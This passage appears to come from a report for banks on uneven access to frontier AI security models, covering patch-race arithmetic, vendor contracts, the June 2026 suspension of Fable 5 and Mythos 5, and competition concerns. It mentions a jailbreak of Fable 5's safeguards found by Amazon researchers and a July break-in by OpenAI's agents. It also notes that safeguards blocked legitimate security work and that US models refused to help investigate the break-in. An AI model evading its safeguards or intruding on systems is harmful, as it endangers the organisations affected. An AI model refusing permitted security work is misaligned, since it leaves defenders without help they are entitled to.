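- *m* is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection. The average time to deploy it is 1/*m* years.
- *s* is the yearly rate at which adversaries get an adequate substitute, for example by theft, by building one, or from a rival's release.
- *t* is the length of the window in years, and *e* is about 2.718.

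The model assumes that both rates are constant, so a defender or adversary who hasn't finished yet is no more likely to finish on day 60 than on day 5. It also treats the defender and the adversary as independent.

The chance that a defender's protection arrives in a short interval *du* around time *u* is *m* *e*^(−*mu*) *du*. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is *e*^(−*su*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the protection arrives in that interval and before the adversary has a substitute. Adding up these chances from time 0 to *t* gives the formula.

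The first part, *m*/(*m* + *s*), is the defender's chance of winning a race with no deadline. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. A defender much faster than the adversary could still fail if the window is too short for either side to finish.

### The 63 days before Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Fable 5 to the public 63 days (about 0.173 years) later, on June 9. In Commey's baseline, *m* is 2.5 and *s* is 0.95, so defenders take about 146 days on average to deploy protection, and adversaries take a little over a year to get a substitute. The first part of the formula is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 1 − *e*^(−3.45 × 0.173), or 0.45. Multiplying them gives about 33%.

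Commey calls these rates illustrative and didn't estimate them from data, so the 33% is not a measurement of Glasswing. The table keeps *s* at 0.95 and varies how long a defender takes.

| Average time to deploy protection | *m* | Chance in 63 days | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 26 | 96% | 96% |
| 146 days | 2.5 | 33% | 70% |
| One year | 1 | 15% | 44% |
| Two years | 0.5 | 8% | 26% |

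Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but the bank still has to test the patch and install it everywhere. Big banks told Mousavizadeh they estimate this takes a year. If they are right, a bank with access had only about a 15% chance of finishing in time.

In a window this short, the bank's repair speed matters much more than the adversary's speed. With no adversary, the bank's chance of finishing in 63 days would rise only from the baseline of 33% to 35%. If adversaries took six months on average, it would fall to 30%. To raise it to 50%, the bank would need to deploy protection in about 82 days on average.

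The baseline chance also depends on the dates chosen, because many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. For a partner with four extra weeks, the chance rises to about 42%.

The window also didn't close completely on June 9. Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse, so an attacker couldn't simply substitute it for Mythos Preview. The government suspension then made it unavailable to everyone until July 1. If the safeguards had held completely, the window would have lasted until someone released a comparable model without them. In early May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind his own and Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. The one-year column is therefore a rough upper estimate, and the true figure probably lies between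 the two columns.

### What the formula leaves out

Assuming a constant repair rate probably overstates defenders' chances of finishing early, since few large repairs finish in the first week. If a fix has two stages, writing and installing, and each takes 73 days on average, the average total is still 146 days. But the chance of finishing both within 63 days is only about 21%, even without an adversary, compared with 35% for a single stage with the same average.

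The formula also covers only one deployment, but a bank may have hundreds of flaws. At the baseline rate, a bank with 300 flaws should expect to fix about 100 of them in time. An attacker may need only one of the other 200, so the bank should start with the flaws that can do the most damage.

Commey acknowledges that the model omits failed fixes, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders, all of which are real problems. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models write patches for six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. A bank that counts every patch it installs as a success would therefore overestimate its *m*. As for leaks, unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when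 the formula would have given adversaries almost no chance of having it.

Commey argues that without records of how long protection takes, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection." The banks with early access could determine which they had by recording when they found each flaw, wrote the fix and finished installing it.

### Whether excluded banks are less safe

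A bank without the best model is not necessarily less safe than one with it, because much of the software in any bank comes from outside, and a fix to that software protects every customer who installs it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers fixed it, and any bank whose products contain wolfSSL benefits from the update, whether or not it has used the model.

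This matters most for small banks, which write little software themselves. Dortch (2026) explains in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* that community banks can't solve the problem by looking only at their own systems, because they depend on vendors for core processing and online banking. Such a bank would gain little from scanning its own code but a lot if its core processor did the same. Many of the organizations that joined Glasswing in June were such vendors, though Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker in the spring that conversations with the industry's core vendors had "barely started."

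Shared software also concentrates the risk. In a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a Federal Reserve study that found nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and security services. A flaw in one of these services can expose all the institutions that use it until the provider finds the flaw and repairs it for all of them.

However, nobody in Glasswing repairs the excluded bank's private code. If a mid-sized bank has written its own mobile app, fraud rules and links between old systems, all the flaws in that code remain until someone looks for them. Early access also helps the admitted bank most with its own private code, so the gap between the two banks should be widest there.

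Published patches can even make the excluded bank temporarily less safe. An attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos Preview make this faster and cheaper. If an attacker needs five days to build an attack from a patch and the bank takes 30 days to install the patch, the bank is exposed for 25 days to a flaw that few people knew about before. A bank that found the flaw itself could have switched off the vulnerable feature before the patch came out.

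There is little sign so far that the patches have led to attacks on a large scale. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers were known to have exploited only two by November. The rate may be different for flaws the partners found themselves.

Security expert Bruce Schneier would rate the excluded bank's disadvantage even lower. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. This probably goes too far. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before, although more than 100 developers worked on the project for about two months, so the model doesn't account for the whole increase. The radare2 maintainer had already fixed everything OpenAI's security program had found when the 372 new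 reports arrived. He thinks much of the result was also due to Anthropic's scanning software. Still, customers of Claude Security fixed thousands of flaws with a public model, so an excluded bank that scanned nothing while it waited for Mythos made its own position worse.

Commey's rates can be used to estimate how much the delay itself might matter. If Fable 5 was as useful to defenders as Mythos Preview and its release did not help attackers, an admitted bank with *m* = 2.5 has about a 72% chance of finishing before an adversary gets an equal capability. An excluded bank that works just as fast but starts 63 days later has about a 62% chance. That is still much better than the 34% chance of an admitted bank that takes two years on average. These figures assume Fable 5 was more useful to defenders than it was, since its safeguards blocked some legitimate security work and the suspension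 soon interrupted access.

Hildebrand made a similar argument for small banks, saying that Bankwell can't match JPMorganChase's spending on security but can compete on "speed of decision-making." This is partly salesmanship, because a small bank can't make a vendor write a patch faster. But it can install the patch quickly once it arrives, and it can take precautions that don't depend on patches, such as requiring multifactor login and keeping full logs. British regulators warned on May 15 that firms that had neglected such basics would probably become "progressively more exposed."

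Either bank can estimate its own *m* without access to any model. If a bank's last 20 urgent patches took an average of 40 days from release to installation on every server, its *m* is about 9, and it would have a 74% chance of finishing within 63 days. That estimate applies only to flaws that already have a patch. The bank has to write its own fixes for flaws in its private code, so it should time a few of those repairs separately.

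## Contracts and buying decisions when access is uneven

A bank can't start fixing a problem it hasn't heard about, and a vendor will report problems reliably only if the contract requires it. Contract negotiations are also the bank's best chance to act on the gaps its reviewers found, because the vendor still wants the sale.

### Turning findings into terms

For each gap the reviewers found, the bank's lawyers can try to get a promise from the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the bank itself has to manage the gap. The periods in the table are examples, not industry standards.

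| Term | What the bank could ask for | What it can do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | A yearly inspection, and another after a serious incident | Ask for written answers about each exception in the SOC 2 report |
| Incident notice | Notice within 72 hours of a suspected breach, including one at a supplier | Follow the vendor's public notices and send it less data |
| Data use | No training on the bank's data, and deletion after a fixed period, backups included | Remove names and account numbers first |
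| Subcontractors | 30 days' notice of a new one, with a right to leave | Check the vendor's list every month |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for another 90 days | Run nightly tests |
| Continuity | A named older model at the same price if the main one goes offline | Line up another vendor |
| Exit | Return of the bank's data, then written proof of deletion | Keep its own copies of instructions, test questions and logs |

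Small differences in wording can decide whether a contract term is useful. A clause that starts the notice period when the vendor "confirms" a breach would have allowed the 17-day delay in the Mixpanel case. A better clause starts the period when the vendor first hears that a supplier may have been breached.

The contract should also state whether each promise covers future models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, which it admitted had "real costs for us with customers". A bank that had negotiated faster deletion for an older model couldn't assume that the promise carried over. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic introduced safeguards for business users that it says protect data as effectively as zero retention would, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

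### What large customers get

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence on who gets which terms. In November 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, requested information about small banks' dealings with their technology suppliers. The request covered AI providers and the companies that run banks' core systems. The law firm Covington reports that the OCC linked consolidation among these suppliers to "reduced negotiating power" for banks. The request drew partly on complaints from small banks, though several also described good relationships with particular suppliers. It gave no figures on how often suppliers refuse a given term.

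The best public comparison of AI contract terms is between the standard and government versions of OpenAI's business agreement. The government version gives US agencies a fairer deadline for ending the agreement if OpenAI weakens its security, but it keeps the same ban on bypassing safeguards, so even a customer as large as the US government didn't get everything it might want.

A large bank can probably negotiate its own audit visits, faster notice of incidents, a higher limit on the vendor's liability and a say over new subcontractors. A small bank will usually get the standard terms. It should focus on terms the vendor can easily grant, such as notice of model changes and an orderly end to the contract, rather than audit visits.

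The bank may also get better terms by buying the model through a cloud provider. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the bank may already have a contract with one of those three that its regulator has seen. The bank's lawyers would have to check that the contract's audit and data terms cover the AI service.

### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 requires every contract for technology services to state where the supplier will process data, whether it may use subcontractors, how the customer gets its data back, and how either side can end the contract. The supplier must also help with incidents that affect the service, either free or at a price agreed in advance.

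Stricter terms apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The contract must give the firm and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect the service, test its contingency plans, and keep providing the service during a transition period if the firm leaves. An EU bank could probably treat the bug-fixing tool as non-critical, since programmers can manage without it for a few weeks. The customer assistant might count as critical if many customers had no other quick way to get answers.

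DORA helps small banks negotiate by limiting which contracts they may sign. A bank has a stronger argument for an audit right when the law forbids it to buy without one, although the vendor can still decline to sell. The supplementary rules let banks pool their audits, which makes the right affordable. They also let a bank use certificates and a vendor's audit reports, but for critical functions it can't rely on those alone indefinitely.

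In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It advises banks to consider most of the same terms, in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't have the force of law and puts no duties on vendors. Under the guidance, a bank with little negotiating power should work out what risks the missing terms would leave. If those risks are too high, it can look for another supplier or do the work itself. Banks may also do better by negotiating as a group.

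The US guidance may soon change. In May 2026, four trade groups proposed reforms to third-party risk management in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The proposal followed a discussion that included generative AI providers, according to ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed new third-party guidance, released for comment on September 11, but the 2023 guidance applies until the agencies replace it. Banks can't use the agencies' revised model risk guidance for generative or agentic AI, because the OCC says it excludes both as "novel and rapidly evolving".

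Small banks could gain more from seeing the OCC's examinations of vendors than from new contract language. A 1962 law lets the agencies examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. According to Covington, the OCC has asked whether it should share parts of its examination reports with more banks. If it examined an AI vendor and shared the results, a small bank would learn some of what a large one learns from an audit visit.

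### How customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers lost access to a model for a reason that few of their contracts covered. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

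On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the weakness Amazon's researchers had found. Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a White House official in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

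At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a license, whether they were inside or outside the US. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

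The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export license. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The decision was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A June 18 letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published also called it a significant new use of these powers.

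On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove reports. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, although customers who bought it through cloud providers had to wait for those providers to restore it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

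Ordinary customers were without Fable 5 for almost 19 days. A service that is down that long is available for about 95% of the year. A promise of 99.9% availability, which is common for cloud services, allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

### Why the government intervened

Officials gave several reasons, which were not entirely consistent. A White House official said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A third official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most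 powerful AI* (2026)).

There was also a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). This would explain the nationality rule better than the jailbreak does, since an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). But by then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, so the government was probably concerned about both diversion and the jailbreak.

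Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had described only a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published its evidence, so a buyer can't tell who was right about the danger.

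A vendor's relations with its government are part of supplier risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, and that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Critics of the June directive saw it as more punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were.

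Kessler also told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order's voluntary process. A vendor's participation may therefore matter more for continuity than as evidence of security. But participation doesn't guarantee continuity, since Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch and still lost access.

### Who kept Mythos Preview and what others used

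The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, which some of Glasswing's roughly 200 members could still use. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would no longer get access.

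The Next Web concludes that access depended on the export rule rather than merit. That is plausible, but two American companies and one European agency are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic hadn't explained how it was deciding. A European bank that had used the preview in its security work had no published rule it could use to determine whether it would still have the model the following week.

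Everyone else still had Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, and rival models such as GPT-5.5. Nobody seems to have published figures on which models Fable 5's customers switched to. Most had probably changed little in three days and went back to the model they had used the week before.

### Preparing for the next shutdown

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner advises companies to check their contract terms on model availability and force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party from duties it can't perform because of something outside its control, such as a government order. Gartner notes that most enterprise agreements weren't written with a government suspension of a model in mind. The bank can't make a vendor break the law, but it can ask for a refund of prepaid fees and the right to end the contract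 if an outage lasts more than, say, ten days.

A bank's backup vendor has to offer a different developer's models. Buying Fable 5 from both Anthropic and a cloud provider would not have helped in June, because the model was unavailable everywhere. Even two US developers may not be enough if the bank needs the newest model from one of them. From June 26 to July 1, ordinary customers could use neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's new GPT-5.6. If each vendor had a 5% chance of losing its newest model in a given quarter, the chance of losing both would be 0.25% with unrelated causes, but could approach 5% if the same government decision would stop both.

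Older models were a safer fallback that month because the government took no action against them. Gartner warns customers against accepting the vendor's automatic substitute and advises them to choose a fallback for each task based on how much harm a worse answer could do. The bank could let its bug-fixing tool switch to Opus 4.8, because programmers already review every change. It might send questions meant for the customer assistant to staff instead, unless the older model has passed the same tests.

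The bank should practice switching to its fallback model. Its engineers could turn off the main model for an afternoon, run the 300 customer questions through the fallback and time the whole process. They might find that a program is set to use "the latest model" by default, so Fable 5 could have gone into use without anyone at the bank approving it. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking model names and routing rules for this reason, and recording when the company suspended a model and what replaced it.

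The nationality rule might also have required customers to keep their foreign employees, contractors and affiliates from using the models, if the government had let Anthropic continue serving Americans. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). The restriction might have covered even indirect use, such as through an internal search tool that sends questions to Fable 5, possibly without the employee knowing.

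Few banks could sort their users this way in an afternoon. A bank can prepare by listing which models each tool calls and who can use it, and by making sure it can turn off one model for one group. Its lawyers should decide in advance what the bank may ask staff about citizenship, because treating employees differently on that basis can break anti-discrimination law. They should also consider whether a foreign customer who chats with the bank's assistant counts as a user of the model.

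### Open-weight models and the senators' letter

Once a bank has downloaded an open-weight model, no vendor can switch it off, but the bank has to run the hardware, install updates and provide safeguards itself. A fallback model only has to be good enough to keep the service running, so it doesn't need to match Fable 5.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the June shutdown was good publicity for them. The Chinese developer Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, and within a week the model led the rankings of openly available models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% the following Monday, Fortune (2026) reported. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described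 the message abroad as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

In their August 3 letter asking for a public framework, five Democratic senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. But they argued that customers who can't predict when they will lose a model "will plan around that uncertainty", and that Chinese models are inexpensive and easy to deploy (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked how the administration would avoid disrupting access for customers and allies, and whether its actions could lead more of them to adopt Chinese models.

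The letter's evidence is suggestive at best. The senators point out that the share price of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, and Z.ai had also just released a strong model. They also cite a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because US models refused to help. This is a good argument against overly strict safeguards, but the company would have had the same trouble even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

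Companies were also becoming more interested in Chinese models for other reasons. In August, Nolan (2026) cited lower prices, easier customization and more control over data, and added that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American business spending. The senators are probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has shown how large it is.

The senators also warn that Chinese models could carry risks of censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property. If the bank runs a model on its own servers, it can keep prompts away from the developer, but it still won't know whether training has given the model some unwanted behavior. The bank should put a Chinese model through the same hostile tests as any other. Z.ai is also on a US trade blacklist, so the bank's lawyers should review any dealings with it.

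### How long a model stays the newest

A bank that reviews every new model carefully may have little time to use it before the next one arrives. Suppose a model is the newest for 62 days and the bank's review takes 45. The bank then has 17 days to use it while it is still the newest. A competitor with the same review process and 20 days of early access needs only 25 more days after general release, which leaves it 37 days, more than twice as long.

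If a model is the newest for *N* days, a company's review takes *R* days and the company gets *E* days of early access, then it can use the model for *N* − max(*R* − *E*, 0) days before a newer one is released, or zero if that is negative. The 2026 release dates of GPT-5.5 (Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026*, 2026) and GPT-5.6 (Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026) show that 62 days is a realistic value for *N*.

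| Model | General release | Successor | Days as newest | Left after a 45-day review | Left with 20 days of early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | GPT-5.6, July 9 | 77 | 32 | 52 |
| Fable 5, from its return | July 1 | Fable 5.1, September 1 | 62 | 17 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | 56 | 11 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Fable 5.2, November 9 | 69 | 24 | 44 |

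The average is 66 days. GPT-5.6 had slightly more than 56 days, because most customers got Astra a few days after it launched. Fable 5 had 84 days from its first release on June 9, but it was suspended for almost 19 of them. A bank that began testing on June 9, stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1 would have finished on August 12, 20 days before the 84 days ended.

A model can also lose its lead before its direct successor appears. Within weeks of Fable 5's return, Anthropic launched Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

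Many customers don't seem to mind using older models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Fable 5, two months after its release, accounted for 11% of what companies spent on Anthropic's models, but its share had stopped growing, according to data from the payments company Ramp. A new model probably does little to improve an assistant that answers questions about account balances. It helps more with fixing bugs, because attackers' tools are improving too.

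Twenty days of early access may also save less than 20 days of review, because the preview can differ from the finished product. If the bank has to repeat eight days of tests after the release, its 37 days fall to 29.

A bank without early access can save time by reviewing only what has changed. If it has already assessed the vendor's data handling, staff access and subcontractors, an update might need 15 days of new tests instead of a full 45-day review. That would leave 47 of the 62 days, ten more than a bank with early access gets if it repeats the full review each time. This only works if the vendor tells the bank what changed, which is another reason to negotiate for notice.

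Shorter reviews also make it easier for one team to cover a second vendor. At one release every 66 days, 45-day reviews for one vendor take up about 68% of a team's time, so two vendors would need more than one team. With 15-day reviews, a single team could cover both and have more than half its time left for other work.

Cutting the tests themselves is riskier. Suppose the newest model is worth an extra $10,000 a day to the bank, and a rushed review gets it into use 20 days earlier, for a gain of $200,000. If a serious incident would cost $5 million, rushing loses money on average if it raises the chance of an incident by more than four percentage points. The tests with hostile messages are the most likely to catch an expensive failure, but they are also the most tempting to drop because they need skilled people and often find nothing.

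The bank could instead approve its plan in stages. After 15 days, the bug-fixing tool could start on code that contains no customer data, while the assistant waits the full 45 days. The bank could then use the newest model for 47 days on the work that benefits most from it, and its customers would keep the older assistant for another month.

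## Effects on competition

A bank that gets a model 20 days early has a head start on other banks as well as on attackers. Early access could also give one security company an advantage over another, or help an AI company compete with customers that sell rival products. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an essential input to weaken firms that compete with it or with its favored customers. The best-documented cases involve AI companies cutting off competitors, but the loudest complaints in 2026 came from European banks.

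### European banks without Mythos

In a speech on April 21, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued that every institution concerned should be able to use the model "to avoid competitive distortions" (Koranyi, *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*). He objected to keeping it for a small group of big US companies, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

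On April 29, Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States". He told Reuters that German banks understood the threat but couldn't test which of their own flaws the model would find.

On the day of Nagel's speech, a source told Reuters that European banks might get the model within days (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* reported that the European Commission was looking for a way to let the banks test their systems with it. But the banks were still waiting on May 19, when Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported a more modest arrangement, in which Anthropic would brief Andrew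 Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. A briefing could warn regulators about the general threat but would not let banks use the model to find flaws in their own code.

Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the government on AI, told Seers that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos by mid-July, most of them the UK operations of US lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Anthropic said then that it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the US and was coordinating further expansion with the US government. Since October, any paying customer has been able to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, but there seems to be no public count of the European banks it has accepted.

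The clearest case of a possible distortion is in Britain, where US banks with the model compete for some of the same customers as British banks without it. However, better security doesn't automatically attract customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that access cuts a bank's yearly chance of a $50 million breach from 4% to 3%. The bank saves an average of $500,000 a year, too little for a large bank to offer noticeably cheaper loans. It also has to pay engineers to fix the flaws the model finds, so its costs may rise before they fall.

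A serious breach at an excluded bank could have a larger effect, because customers might leave. Corporate clients might also prefer a bank that can say it has scanned its systems with the best model. Neither Nagel nor Theurer gave evidence that any bank had lost customers, and they could hardly have had any so early in the program. Testing the claim now would require comparing breach losses, insurance premiums and deposits at similar banks with and without the model.

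Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told the excluded banks that lack of access was no excuse for slow patching, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. On July 7 the ECB asked the chief executives of the largest euro area banks to submit plans by October 31 for defending against AI-enabled attacks (Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026)). The excluded banks therefore had to write these plans with less information about their own weaknesses than their American competitors had.

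Some of the banks also started looking for another supplier. BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank, is one of several European institutions helping the French developer Mistral build a cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. If Mistral succeeds, Anthropic's restrictions will have helped create a competitor. That would be good for competition in the long run, but the project did not improve the banks' security this year.

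### Security companies inside and outside Glasswing

Security companies may lose more than banks do without early access, because the model can improve the products they sell. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the original partners in Project Glasswing, while many smaller security firms did not get access. Singh argues in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* that this gives companies that were already large an advantage in the market.

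The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Palo Alto Networks found and announced far more flaws than usual, which should make its products safer but doesn't show that it won customers. Elisity, which sells network security tools, advertised its approval, so it presumably expects buyers to care. No published study seems to have compared the sales of partners with those of similar companies outside the program.

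Share prices could help measure these effects, but only with a careful comparison. Suppose the partners' shares rose 3% in the week after the April announcement while those of other security companies fell 2%. The gap might mean that investors valued membership. But Anthropic had picked mostly large companies, so it might also mean that investors expected large companies to cope better with AI in general. The June expansion would make a better test because it was broader, but Anthropic didn't name the new members in its announcement.

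Anthropic also competes directly with some security companies. Its code scanner, Claude Security, can use Mythos 5, while the maker of a rival scanner needs Anthropic's approval to build a Mythos model into a product. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for this rule, but it has a commercial interest when it decides whether a competitor's product is safe enough.

Singh thinks Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. The partners might break it by sharing valuable information only among themselves, or by jointly shutting others out. Google, for example, could secure its browser before its competitors could secure theirs.

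The claim that the partners jointly excluded others looks weak, because Section 1 requires an agreement and Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself. US law gives a company acting alone much more freedom to choose its customers. The information-sharing claim is somewhat stronger. According to Anthropic, the partners asked for the confidentiality terms that, until May, restricted what they could tell outsiders. But those terms covered security flaws, and nobody has reported that the partners discussed prices or customers.

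### When an AI company supplies its competitors

In 2025 Anthropic cut off access to some Claude models for Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Claude by default. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses the case to argue for new rules. Windsurf had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2025, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. On May 5 the press reported that the two companies had a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice of the cutoff. Some frustrated users left for competing tools.

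Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Both may be true, since computing capacity was limited and few companies want to supply their main competitor. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf regardless of who owns Windsurf, and outsiders can't tell how much this competition influenced its decision.

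OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes another coding tool, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf had lost access to the models because of press reports about the OpenAI sale, and a bank whose programmers used Windsurf would have had five days to test a replacement.

Press reports in January 2026 said that Anthropic had also cut off a customer's customer, by stopping xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. That seems too strong for xAI, which could use its own frontier models. The case is more worrying for Cursor, because a supplier that can choose its customers' customers has a good deal of control over their business.

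An AI company can also favor a business without cutting anyone off. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so OpenAI has some reason to give Harvey better service than other legal startups. There is no evidence that it does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did find a case of favoritism earlier in the supply chain, where a large cloud provider gave a big AI developer priority over a startup for its best chips.

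### A neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan propose requiring AI companies to treat similarly situated customers alike in access, speed, cost and quality. The requirement would also cover a company's own products, so Anthropic couldn't give Claude Code better service than a competing tool. Companies could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers didn't discriminate unreasonably. The requirement would have exceptions for unlawful activity, AI projects of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer an act of Congress, because an FTC rule would be challenged in court, lawsuits are slow, and companies have little reason to restrain themselves.

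Ramzanali and Rajan see a need for the rule because few companies supply the models. According to a 2025 analysis by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic received 40% of spending on model access, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The usual objection is that no developer stays ahead for long. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a series of brief monopolies can still do lasting damage, because small leads grow quickly in a fast-moving market. They are probably right about coding tools, whose users can switch in a day and may never come back. If a bank's assistant uses an older model for two months, the bank's customers are much less likely to leave.

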